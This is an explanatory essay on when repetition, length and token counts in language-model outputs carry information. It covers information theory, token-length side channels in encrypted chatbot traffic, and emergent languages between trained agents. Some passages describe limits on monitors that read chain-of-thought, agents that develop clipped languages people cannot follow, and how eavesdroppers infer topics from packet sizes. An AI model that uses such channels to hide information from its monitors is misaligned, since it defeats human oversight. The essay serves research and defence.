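# When repetition and token counts carry meaning in the outputs of language models

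## What it means for a count or a repetition to carry information

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. "Tokenize", for instance, may split into "token" and "ize", and commas and full stops are usually separate tokens. The model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Besides its meaning, the resulting text has surface statistics, which are properties that a person could count without knowing the language. They include the number of tokens, the lengths of the words, the amount of punctuation, and the number of times the same token appears in a row (the run length).

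Language models sometimes repeat a word dozens of times, fill a line with dots, or write several pages in reply to a question that needed one sentence. These oddities often carry no information, but safety researchers want to know when they do indicate something about the model, such as a number it is tracking, how sure it is of an answer, or what it is about to do.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream at every token position and updates it layer by layer. In the attention step, each position takes in information from earlier positions, so the last word of a question can draw on the first. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's outputs or internal states to find problems. Researchers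 often train a probe to find out what the internal states contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a probe as a classifier that learns from positive and negative examples to detect a concept in the model's internal numbers.

### Four things a surface statistic can be

A long queue outside a bakery is evidence that the bread is good, although nobody in the queue is sending a message. A surface statistic of a model's output can carry information in the same way. If a model writes more when a problem is harder, the length of its answer is a by-product that indicates how hard the problem is, whether or not anything reads it.

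A ship sounds one short blast on its horn when it is turning to starboard and two when it is turning to port. The count is a code because the sender varies it and the receiver uses it to recover a message.

Someone adding up a restaurant bill may mutter "let me see, let me see" while doing the sum. The muttering helps only by giving them time. Tokens can similarly serve as a workspace for a transformer. Each extra token adds a position with its own residual stream, which the model may use for internal computation regardless of the token's meaning. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, are the standard test case.

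Noise is repetition or length that carries no information about the variable in question, such as the row of j's that a stuck key prints. The same row is excellent evidence about the keyboard, so whether a statistic is noise, or a by-product, depends on what one wants to know.

Readers can rarely tell from the text alone which of the four they are looking at. A hundred dots look the same whether the model is computing something while it produces them or has got stuck.

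### Measuring the information

Mutual information is the usual measure of how much one variable tells about another. In words, it is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y. The formula is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) · p(y) is what that probability would be if the two had nothing to do with each other. For unrelated variables the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits, and one bit settles one yes-or-no question at even odds.

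Suppose half the questions given to a model are hard and half of its answers are long. If the long answers always go with the hard questions, length carries one bit of information about difficulty. If length matches difficulty nine times in ten, it carries only 0.53 bits, and if it matches five times in ten, it carries none.

A positive figure means that a good enough reader could extract the information, though actual readers may not be able to. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study this for monitors that read a model's chain of thought to predict some property of its output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. They compare an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with one that sees only the prompt. Seeing the reasoning improves accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual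 information, in nats, between the reasoning and the property given the prompt. If I is 0.005, for example, the gain is at most ten percentage points. Real monitors do worse than ideal ones, and Anwar and colleagues distinguish two causes. A monitor may fail to interpret the reasoning and so mispredict the output, or it may predict the output correctly but misjudge whether that output has the property.

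### Why a tally is usually a poor code

Mutual information measures how much information a statistic carries in actual use. A statistic's capacity is the most it could carry if a sender used it as well as possible. A sender who can write the same token anywhere from 0 to 100 times has 101 possible messages, so the count can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A single token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits.

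One freely chosen token therefore carries much more information than a run of up to a hundred identical tokens. The run also takes 50 tokens on average if all the messages are equally common. Runs would have to go up to 99,999 tokens to match the single token, because doubling the maximum length adds only one bit, whereas each additional freely chosen token adds 16.6.

Both figures are overestimates. A sentence that has to read naturally leaves far fewer than 100,000 options at each step, and the tally assumes that sender and receiver count perfectly. If the count may be off by up to five in either direction, only about ten well-spaced run lengths can be reliably told apart. The capacity then drops to 3.3 bits, which is still more than the one bit needed for a yes or no.

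A tally therefore makes sense as a code when sending 50 tokens is no more of a burden than sending one, or when something restricts the choice of words, as with a ship's horn that has only one note. A reader who can't see the words faces the same kind of restriction, and such readers are common on the internet.

### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually stream their answers: the server sends each token, or small group of tokens, as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the content of these packets but adds only a small constant to their size. Cloudflare's blog post *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from the start of an answer about Portugal, where a 95-byte packet held the token "Port" and the next, of 93 bytes, held "ug".

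Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, asked how much of an answer an eavesdropper could recover from the lengths of its tokens. Many sentences can fit the same lengths. "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. Because assistants write predictably, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. On 10,000 GPT-4 answers, it captured the topic of the opening segment, roughly a sentence, in 54.5 percent of cases and came very close to the original in 28.9 percent. For whole answers, it captured the topic in 38 percent of cases. When they trained the same system on general web text instead of GPT-4's answers, its success on opening segments fell to about 5 percent, even though the lengths were the same. Most of what an eavesdropper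 could recover therefore depended on knowing how the assistant tends to write.

The number of tokens in an output can carry information by itself. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) used only this count to identify the target language in translation tasks, with more than 75 percent precision. An observer can estimate the count from how long the answer takes.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), from Microsoft, studies a narrower task, in which an eavesdropper tries to tell whether a user is asking about one particular topic, here the legality of money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of that question, many times over, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. On a score where 100 percent is perfect and guessing earns about 50, the best classifier for each model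 passed 97 percent for 17 of the models, and the lowest result was 71.2, for an Amazon model. Most of the signal came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, classifiers scored 100.0 percent using sizes alone and 64.3 at best using timing alone.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that for 17 models an eavesdropper could pick out some of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. This projection deserves more caution than the scores because it was tested on at most 11,716 unrelated conversations. Finding no false alarms in a sample that size is compatible with a true rate of about one in 4,000, and at that rate false alarms would outnumber real hits. They themselves call for a conservative reading.

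Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider could often learn from packet sizes alone what a conversation is about, and sometimes how an answer begins. Padding reduces this risk by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece before the server encrypts it, so that packet size no longer tracks token length. Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted some version of it. In a test on GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the topic classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, probably because timing and accumulated sizes still revealed some information. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's public account of the work, treats the remaining risk as no longer practical. That seems plausible for a rare topic in a large volume of traffic, though 92.9 percent is still far better than guessing. Sending packets of uniform size at a fixed rate would protect users much better,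 but it would use considerably more bandwidth and slow responses. Few services go that far. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found full defences in only one of seven common ways of deploying a chatbot.

How much an observer can learn from encrypted traffic depends heavily on which statistic they use. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from ten models and estimated how much it revealed about which model was answering. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The sizes of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction) carried an estimated 3.02 of those bits. A classifier using burst sizes identified the right model 86.9 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent using the total volume of the response and 10 percent by guessing.

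The information an eavesdropper gets from packet sizes is an unintended by-product. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) attributes such leaks to designs that put efficiency first, and finds no fault in the encryption itself.

### Three questions to ask of any case

When a surface statistic appears to be linked to a variable of interest, three questions are the most useful for interpreting the link. Does the statistic predict the variable on new data? Does changing the statistic change what the reader or the model does? Does a more ordinary explanation, such as the difficulty of the task, account for the link?

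A pattern found by searching a set of examples may be an accident of those examples, which is why new data matter. Pouryousef and colleagues computed 176 statistics for each exchange, and with that many, a few will correlate with almost any outcome by chance. They therefore tested their classifiers on prompts not used in training. McDonald and Bar Or likewise held back 20 of their 100 phrasings for testing.

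The fact that a statistic predicts something doesn't show that anything uses it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of artificial agents on a game in which each agent picks an action and the payoffs change every round. The agents could exchange symbols before acting, and the symbols came to predict the sender's next action. The experimenters then trained new agents and replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the messages could not help. The mutual information between an agent's own symbol and its own action was still 0.198, compared with 0.202 when the messages were intact. This was because the same network layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of symbol. When Lowe and colleagues gave each choice its own network, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

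The symbols looked like a code but were a by-product, and only an intervention could show the difference. If changing the statistic changes what a receiver does, that is reason to think the statistic is a code. If removing a stretch of tokens makes a model's answers worse, but replacing them with irrelevant tokens does not, the model is probably using the stretch as a workspace.

A probe may decode a concept from the residual stream with high accuracy even if later layers never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes. To test such a hypothesis, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes.

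Even in careful studies, some results have duller explanations. In the traffic study by Pouryousef and colleagues, a classifier had to identify which of six types a request belonged to, such as a summary, code or a mathematics problem. Some types had longer prompts, and the classifier reached 51.7 percent accuracy from the packets carrying the request alone, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. When the researchers removed those packets, it still reached 67.4 percent from the responses alone, so prompt length could not explain that result.

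A probe's success may be due to the probe itself rather than to information in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorising them. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first one's success is weak evidence about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning text. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of thought will lead to a correct answer when transplanted into a run without one. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained the probes again. The original probes scored higher than the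 retrained ones by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If longer answers are wrong more often, the first explanation to consider is question difficulty. Hard questions get longer answers and more wrong ones, so length will predict error across a mixed set of questions even if it reflects nothing about how the model handled any one of them. Comparing many answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. If the longer answers are still wrong more often, something else must explain it.

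## Agents that invent a language and fill it with repeated symbols

It is hard to say why a language model repeats a word, because the repetition could come from anything in its training text. Repetition is easier to study in a language invented during an experiment. Researchers create such languages by training pairs of neural networks to communicate with symbols that start out meaning nothing. Any pattern in the messages must then come from the task, the networks or the training, and researchers can change each of these to see its effect. In one such experiment, the networks learned to communicate almost perfectly, using messages made up largely of the same few symbols repeated many times.

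### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in 1969 to explain how signs could acquire meaning without prior agreement. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained two networks, a speaker and a listener, on the following version.

1. A program draws one of 1,000 inputs and shows it to the speaker. The inputs are arbitrary items with no features in common.
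2. The speaker writes symbols one at a time from a fixed alphabet, which includes an end marker. Messages have a maximum length, 30 symbols in the main experiments, and the program adds the end marker itself if the speaker reaches the limit.
3. The listener reads the whole message and guesses which of the 1,000 inputs the speaker saw.
4. A correct guess counts as a success for both networks, and training adjusts both to make successes more likely.

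Nobody tells the speaker what to write. Both networks are LSTMs, an older and smaller design than the transformer. They process one symbol at a time and keep a memory that they update at each step.

The inputs follow a power law, as words do in human languages. The input of rank r appears with probability (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000), so the most common input appears 13 percent of the time, the second half as often, and the last one-thousandth as often. A run counted as successful if the listener identified more than 99 percent of the inputs in a final test that used each input once. In the settings that Chaabouni and colleagues report, an average of 25 runs in 48 met this standard, and their findings describe only the pairs that succeeded.

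### The shortest possible code

Zipf's law of abbreviation is the tendency of more frequent words to be shorter. For example, English speakers use "the" far more often than "refrigerator". According to *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (2015), the law holds in every language tested. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) found the same for the duration of spoken words in 46 languages from 14 families.

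Giving short words to common meanings saves effort, and it is possible to work out the most that anyone could save. Suppose the alphabet has a symbols, one of which is the end marker. A message of length n must finish with the end marker, and each of the other n − 1 places can hold any of the remaining a − 1 symbols, so there are (a − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ messages of that length. The shortest code on average hands these out in order, shortest messages to commonest inputs. The input of rank r then gets a message of length

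l(r) = the smallest n for which 1 + (a − 1) + (a − 1)² + … + (a − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ r

With three symbols (A, B and the end marker), there is one message of length 1 (the end marker alone), two of length 2 and four of length 3. The most common input gets length 1, the next two get length 2, and the inputs ranked fourth to seventh get length 3. With 40 symbols the counts are 1, 39 and 1,521, so all 1,000 inputs fit into messages of three symbols or fewer. The average length, weighted by how often each input occurs, is 2.29. The thousand most common English words average 3.68 letters when weighted the same way.

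### Messages that run to the limit

The trained networks' messages averaged 29.40 symbols out of a possible 30. Because the inputs in this game occur with very unequal frequencies, identifying one takes about 7.5 bits on average, while a 30-symbol message in a 40-symbol alphabet can carry about 153 bits.

The most common inputs also got the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law. To test whether this was chance, Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled the messages among the inputs 100,000 times. With alphabets of 5, 10 and 40 symbols, the average length weighted by input frequency was significantly higher for the real assignment than for the shuffled ones. With 1,000 symbols, there was no relation between frequency and length. The reversal is small, and it matters less than the fact that nearly all the messages are long. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) repeated the 40-symbol game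 and found a mean length of 29.6 symbols when every input counted equally and 29.91 when common inputs counted for more.

The agents' messages consist mostly of repeated symbols. By chance, a symbol that makes up a fifth of all the text should follow itself in 4 percent of adjacent pairs. Chaabouni and colleagues compared the ten most common symbols against this kind of baseline. In over 97.5 percent of runs with the 30-symbol limit, the symbols followed themselves more often than chance predicts. Raising the length limit increased the repetition, and human words showed no similar pattern. In one run with a five-symbol alphabet, the messages for the third and fourth most common inputs both open with a 1, two 4s, a string of 1s and then a string of 4s.

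### Where the length comes from

An untrained speaker picks every symbol with equal probability, like a monkey at a typewriter. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023), which includes a rerun of the 1,000-input game, points out what follows for length. If each keystroke has a 1-in-a chance of being the end marker, the expected length is a, so bigger alphabets produce longer messages before any learning has happened. With 40 symbols, about half of all random messages would reach the 30-symbol limit. Some of the length in that setting therefore needs no further explanation, and the five-symbol alphabet makes a fairer test. These are the mean lengths that Chaabouni and colleagues report, weighted by frequency:

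| Code | 5 symbols | 40 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 3.55 | 2.29 |
| Random typing | 7.56 | 21.30 |
| Trained networks | 26.98 | 29.40 |

With five symbols, training makes messages more than three times as long as random typing would. If each input must have its own message, random typing with a small alphabet follows Zipf's law, because short messages are the most likely and the most common inputs tend to get them first. Training removes this pattern. Because random typing can produce it, some researchers doubt that the law alone shows that human languages economise on effort.

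Chaabouni and colleagues trace the change to the listener. They fed several kinds of message to 50 untrained listeners and measured how far apart the messages left the listeners' internal states. The trained speakers' long messages spread the states further than the shortest possible code, human words and, except with the largest alphabet, random typing. A listener whose states are already far apart has less to learn, so a speaker that happens to write long messages will succeed sooner, and training will reinforce the habit. This explanation is plausible, but average distance is an imperfect measure of how easily a listener confuses messages. If half the messages left the listener in nearly the same state and the other half left it in a distant one, the average would be large even though the listener couldn't tell many pairs apart.

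Training does not penalise the speaker, an LSTM, for long messages, whereas people get tired of talking. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 per symbol to the training loss, the mean length in the 40-symbol game fell from 29.40 to 7.22 and the messages began to follow Zipf's law. Training also became slower and failed more often. In the 1,000-symbol game, a penalty of 1 per symbol brought the messages close to the shortest possible code, but with higher penalties the networks never learned to communicate. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review by Galke and Raviv, lists following Zipf's law among several human-like properties that neural agents' languages lacked until researchers added a suitable bias.

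Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, found the same in a game about pictures of coloured shapes. Without any pressure, every message ran to the maximum length. A penalty that favoured fewer words and earlier endings cut the average from 11 symbols to 6.1, while accuracy fell only from 99 to 98 percent. They describe the shorter messages as reusing symbols more, because the number of distinct symbols per message fell by 26 percent. But length fell by 45 percent, so each distinct symbol appeared about 1.7 times per message, down from about 2.3, and the messages became less repetitive relative to their length.

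### Which symbols the listener depends on

If a message can shrink from 30 symbols to 7 and still work, most of the original symbols presumably carried little information. Rita and colleagues tested this by taking a message that the listener understood and replacing one symbol at a time with a random one. They called a symbol informative if replacing it changed the listener's guess. They restored each symbol before testing the next, and tested every position except the end marker.

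Messages in the standard version of the game had an average of 3.33 informative symbols, which Rita and colleagues call the effective length. The share of informative symbols, or information density, was 11 percent. Nearly all the informative symbols were at the very end of the message, probably because the listener answers only after the last symbol and recurrent networks tend to forget what they read early on. When Rita and colleagues counted only the informative symbols, they found that more common inputs had shorter messages, as Zipf's law predicts. In effect, the networks had developed a short, efficient code and put about 25 symbols of padding in front of it.

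This explains why a simple penalty on length can fail. Rita and colleagues used a penalty that switches on only once the networks communicate well. With an ordinary listener, the penalty made the speaker shorten its messages, which lowered accuracy and switched the penalty off again, so the messages stayed long. The researchers therefore also used an "impatient" listener, which guesses after every symbol and is rewarded during training for being right early. This moves the informative symbols to the front and leaves the padding at the back, where the speaker can safely drop it. With both changes, the mean length, counting every input equally, was 5.49 symbols, compared with 5.46 for words in four human languages. Information density rose to 60 percent, and the repetitive pattern disappeared.

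### What the replacement test can miss

The 11 percent figure is best read as a minimum. Suppose a speaker sends AAA for yes and BBB for no, and the listener goes by the majority. Changing any single symbol never changes the listener's guess, so the replacement test would give an information density of zero, even though the three symbols together carry the whole answer. Engineers use this kind of repetition to protect messages against errors, and one would expect to find it in a long run of identical symbols. Replacing whole runs at once, or the first 20 symbols together, would be a stricter test.

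The test also keeps message length fixed, so it can't detect a listener that relies on where the message stops. This hardly matters for the standard networks, since almost every message reaches the length limit, but it matters more for the shortened languages, where length varies from input to input.

A more basic limitation is that the test measures only the information the listener uses, and a message can contain more. Rita and colleagues write that there is almost no information about the input before the last symbols. The sample messages that Chaabouni and colleagues print suggest otherwise, at least for their own runs. The messages for the most common and third most common inputs begin visibly differently, so someone who knew the language could often rule out one of those inputs long before the end. The symbols sent by Lowe and colleagues' agents also contained information that went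 unused, since they predicted the agents' actions although nobody could read them.

Some evidence also suggests that the padding helps the networks learn. In Rita and colleagues' training runs, messages grew longer while accuracy stayed low, and communication became reliable only after the messages passed about 25 symbols. The extra steps might give the listener better-separated states, as the experiment with untrained listeners suggests, or they might act as a workspace. In either case, a trained listener could ignore most individual symbols even though the pair would never have succeeded without them.

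### Language models playing the same game

Large language models are already fluent in human languages when these games begin, and they usually learn from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), two copies of Llama 3 70B each started with nonsense words, such as "watopo", for 15 of 27 possible items. The items differed in shape, colour and number (one, two or three of the shape). In each turn one copy named an item and the other picked it out from four candidates. The new name then replaced the old one in the speaker's vocabulary, so the language could drift.

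The pairs picked the right item about 70 percent of the time in the first round and 75 percent later, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Their names grew longer from round to round, whereas human players' names usually get shorter. As in the games between small networks, there was no penalty for longer names.

Language models can shorten their messages drastically when length is penalised. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent saw the symptoms and the other had the list of remedies, and every character they sent used up one second of their time. With 2,000 seconds, the agents kept writing English. With 150 seconds and a chance to discuss their conventions between rounds, agents running on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 developed clipped languages that people could not follow. Penalising length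 removed the repetition from the small networks' messages, but here it removed the English as well. A wordy exchange may therefore be better than a clipped one for anyone who wants to monitor such agents.

### How one word comes to name several things

The language models gave several items the same name, whereas the small networks produced long runs of repeated symbols. In the run with the most systematic language, "wipisu" meant one orange and one blue item of the third shape, and one green item of the first. Across the 15 simulations that Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran in 2024, the 27 items shared an average of about 17 distinct names by the end. When the researchers passed the language on to fresh copies of the model for eight generations, the number fell from about 19 to 14.

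They call such vocabularies degenerate and suggest that a feedback loop produces them. The model chooses each name by continuing a list of earlier ones, always picking the most likely continuation. Once a name appears twice, perhaps by mistake, a third copy becomes more likely, and so on until a few names dominate the list. Some reasoning models fall into loops that look similar. To test this conjecture about vocabularies, they propose making the choice of words more random. They also offer another possible cause, that the models were under too little pressure to be understood.

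People playing under the same rules reuse names less often than language models do. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) ran the game with 15 pairs of people in *Shaping Shared Languages*. In the final test, 84.1 percent of the human pairs' names were distinct, compared with 62.1 percent for pairs of language models. The human pairs also improved from 52 to 80 percent correct over four rounds, while the models hardly improved after the first round.

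Still, two meanings can share a name without causing much confusion, because context usually shows which one is meant. English speakers use "bank" for both a river bank and a savings bank, and a listener choosing among four candidates has plenty of context. Kouwenhoven and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2025 study, where the share of distinct names explained only about 9 percent of the variation in the model pairs' success.

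*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini had 27 possible messages for eight objects, and the prompt told the sender to give different objects different codes. The sender could see only the last 20 rounds, and it ended up using a shared message for 75 percent of the objects. The receiver, which again had four candidates, was still right 66 percent of the time. A receiver can often choose correctly even when objects share messages. If the eight objects formed four pairs and each pair shared a message, the receiver would have to guess only when both objects in the target's pair were among the candidates. That would happen three times in seven, and half of those guesses would be right, so accuracy would be 79 percent with four messages instead of eight.

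Memory seems to matter as well. In a version with 25 possible messages, Talebirad and colleagues compared agents with and without a private notebook. With the notebook, 33 percent of objects shared a message with another object, and accuracy was 87 percent. Without it, 63 percent did, and accuracy was 75 percent. There were only three runs of each, and the results for sharing varied widely, so this is suggestive at most. But it fits the idea that a sender that can't look up its earlier names for objects will reuse whatever messages it can currently see.

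Duplicate messages can also survive because nothing selects against them. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, paired two different models, GLM-5 as sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver. A third model read the results and rewrote each agent's instructions, and a rewrite was kept if it scored better on a small set of trial objects. The harder of their two games had 216 objects, 256 possible messages and 20 candidates per round. The sender's instructions eventually gave 124 of the 216 objects a message shared with another object, and accuracy on new objects was 11 percent, compared with 5 percent for guessing. With so few trials, instructions that gave different objects the same message could be kept by luck.

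Anand and colleagues then deducted points whenever a set of instructions gave two objects the same message. In four of seven attempts, the sender settled on a code in which, on average, between four and five of the 216 objects shared a message with another object. The other three attempts averaged 23. Even when few objects shared a message, accuracy stayed near 10 percent until the receiver's instructions improved too. After changes to the receiver's memory and training, one run in ten reached 88 percent accuracy on new objects. When a different model rewrote the receiver's instructions, all four runs reached about that level.

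### Code, redundancy or noise

In the small networks' messages, the last few symbols are certainly code, because changing them changes what the listener guesses. The long runs before them are harder to classify. They differ somewhat between inputs, so they are probably not pure noise. "Redundancy" seems the best word for most of them, because they partly repeat information that the listener gets from the ending. Replacing one symbol at a time can't show how much of the padding works as protection or as a workspace, and how much does nothing.

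Information is lost when several items share a name, and "collapse" is a fair description when the number of names keeps falling from one generation to the next. "Wipisu" did not distinguish blue from orange, but the listener could still tell from it that there was one item rather than two or three. Whether that makes it a bad name depends on which candidates the listener has to choose among.

Repetition can be informative even to a reader who doesn't know the code. In the easier game that Anand and colleagues used, each object was a string of four letters, and a natural code gives every letter its own block of three symbols. If an object's second and third letters are the same, applying this code consistently makes the second and third blocks of its message the same too. A receiver could therefore discard every candidate with a different pattern of repeats without knowing what any block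 stood for. Anand and colleagues calculate that this method alone would yield 58.9 percent accuracy among eight candidates, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. They rightly use the higher figure as the baseline, and their best pair of agents reached 90.6 percent.

The plainest case of repetition as code came from human players in the 2025 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Some of them showed how many shapes there were by writing the name that many times, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. The method is easy to understand and works well up to three, the highest number in the game.

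## Agents that must tell each other a number

The players who wrote "pufepufe" for two green shapes were using a tally, a message with one symbol for each thing counted. The alternative is a label, an arbitrary message that stands for the number as a whole. "Seven" is a label because nothing in the word shows how many it means, and it is no longer than "three". In the most direct test so far, trained networks used labels to communicate quantities, although their readiness to repeat symbols might suggest that they would tally.

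### Messages about dots

In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained a sender and a receiver to play a signalling game with pictures of one to five black dots. The sender sent a message of up to five tokens, and the receiver had to choose, from five pictures, the one with the same number of dots as the sender's. In the harder version, the right answer was a new picture with that number of dots, so describing where the dots lay would not help.

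More dots usually means more ink, so Mihai and colleagues kept the black area between 5 and 10 percent of every picture to stop agents from using total ink as a cue. But this tends to make each dot smaller as the number of dots grows, so a network could often tell one dot from five by size alone. Both agents also processed the pictures through a vision network already trained on images with text, so they may have had some information about number from the start. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which codes agents settle on than about whether they can learn the idea of number from scratch.

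With five-token messages, the receiver was right 94 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Changing the vocabulary size between 3, 5, 10 and 100 tokens made little difference. Mihai and colleagues ran each setting three times and found that the agents' messages for different numbers had no meaningful parts in common.

Some numbers probably had more than one message. The paper reports a conditional entropy of about 1.14 for the three smaller vocabularies and 0.76 for the largest. These figures make more sense as the variation among messages for the same number, which would mean each number had roughly two or three interchangeable messages, as English has "couch" and "sofa". The paper defines the measure as the uncertainty about the number once the message is known, but that can't be right, because a receiver that chooses among five numbers and is correct 95 percent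 of the time can have at most 0.39 bits of uncertainty left.

In another version, with a vocabulary of three tokens and messages of variable length, Mihai and colleagues penalised long messages. The messages became shorter with little loss of accuracy. Such a penalty discourages tallying, which needs an average of three tokens for the numbers one to five. Labels need an average of only 1.4, because three of the numbers can have one token each and the other two can have two tokens each (leaving aside any end marker).

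Mihai and colleagues also varied how often each number came up. In one set of runs, the number of training pictures rose from 100 with one dot to 700 with five, and in another the order was reversed. The agents did not use shorter messages for the more common numbers, and accuracy barely changed. Mihai and colleagues suggest that the messages did not get shorter because length was not penalized, but their supplement lists a small length penalty for these runs, which may have been too weak to matter. A sevenfold difference in frequency is also small compared with the thousandfold difference in Chaabouni and colleagues' game.

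### What a tally would do with an unseen number

After training the sender on pictures of one to five dots, Mihai and colleagues showed it pictures with more. It typically reused its message for five. Agents trained on larger ranges, such as one to twenty, behaved similarly.

Suppose two pairs of agents train on pictures of one, two, four and five dots but never see three. The first pair uses the labels BCA, CC, AB and CAB, while the second uses a tally of A, AA, AAAA and AAAAA. Both senders then get a picture of three dots. The second sender can write AAA, and its receiver can find the right picture if it has learned to match tokens to dots, even though neither agent has seen that message before. The first sender has no label for three, so it will probably write CC or AB, and its receiver will choose two dots or four.

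Testing the sender with six dots would be less useful for telling the two kinds of code apart. With a limit of five tokens, a tallying sender would write AAAAA for six, the same message as for five. With either kind of code, the sender would therefore reuse the message for the largest familiar number. Unfamiliar numbers within the range are a better test, and Mihai and colleagues found no sign of a system there either.

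One would also expect labels if training settled on any code that works. Three tokens in five places make 243 possible messages, so there are about 813 billion ways to give each of five numbers a different message. Only about 7.7 million of these codes, or one in 106,000, are tallies, in which the same token always appears exactly as many times as there are dots, whatever fills the other places. A game that rewards correct answers about familiar numbers gives the agents no reason to prefer tallies.

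### A countdown in the letters

The codes that networks develop are not random, and quantity can affect messages that are not tallies. Guo's master's thesis, *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), prints complete vocabularies from two games. In both, the speaker received a collection of up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B, and sent exactly four letters from an alphabet of ten. In one game the listener had to rebuild the collection, and in the other it had to pick the collection out from several. A full tally was impossible because a message had only four letters and a collection could have ten objects.

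Guo could see no clear pattern in the messages, but the more two collections differed in their numbers of As and Bs, the more their messages tended to differ. The correlation was 0.60 in the rebuilding game and 0.45 in the picking game, compared with 0.01 for a language that assigned messages at random.

In each vocabulary, the average count of one letter falls with every added object until it reaches zero. In the rebuilding game, messages contain the letter t three times for one object, once on average for five, and never for eight or more. In the picking game, messages contain the letter x an average of 3.5 times for one object, 1.2 times for five, and never for nine or more.

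This pattern is too loose to be a tally, since messages about five objects contain anywhere from zero to two t's. It is at least a by-product, and someone who didn't know the language could use it to make a rough guess at the total. It probably comes from the network that reads the collection, which adds up a contribution from each object and so ends up in similar states for similar quantities. A decline at every step in both vocabularies is hard to attribute to chance, even though each vocabulary comes from a single training run and choosing a letter after the fact can always produce some pattern.

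Guo also tested whether new listeners could handle collections that were not in their training. They could, but these collections were new combinations of familiar quantities, so the result gives little evidence of how the listeners would handle larger numbers.

A more readable code appeared when Guo gave the speaker the two counts directly and trained a chain of speakers, each of which first learned from its predecessor's messages. The first letter then gave the number of As and the second the number of Bs, so "tv" meant seven As and five Bs. Like digits, the letters are labels whose meaning depends on their position. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019) also got a fairly regular code from pictures, but not when the speaker received the objects as an unordered collection. They report one run per condition,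 and their two-letter messages were too short to tally up to ten objects.

### Words for ranges and words built by rule

Two other experiments produced number systems that resemble human ones, in settings where a tally could not have appeared. In *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson, 2021), the sender described a number from 1 to 20 with a single word from a vocabulary of ten. It therefore could not repeat words, and it had too few to name every number separately. The reward depended on how close the listener's guess was. Under one of the three reward rules, a guess that was off by one still earned 95 percent of the full reward.

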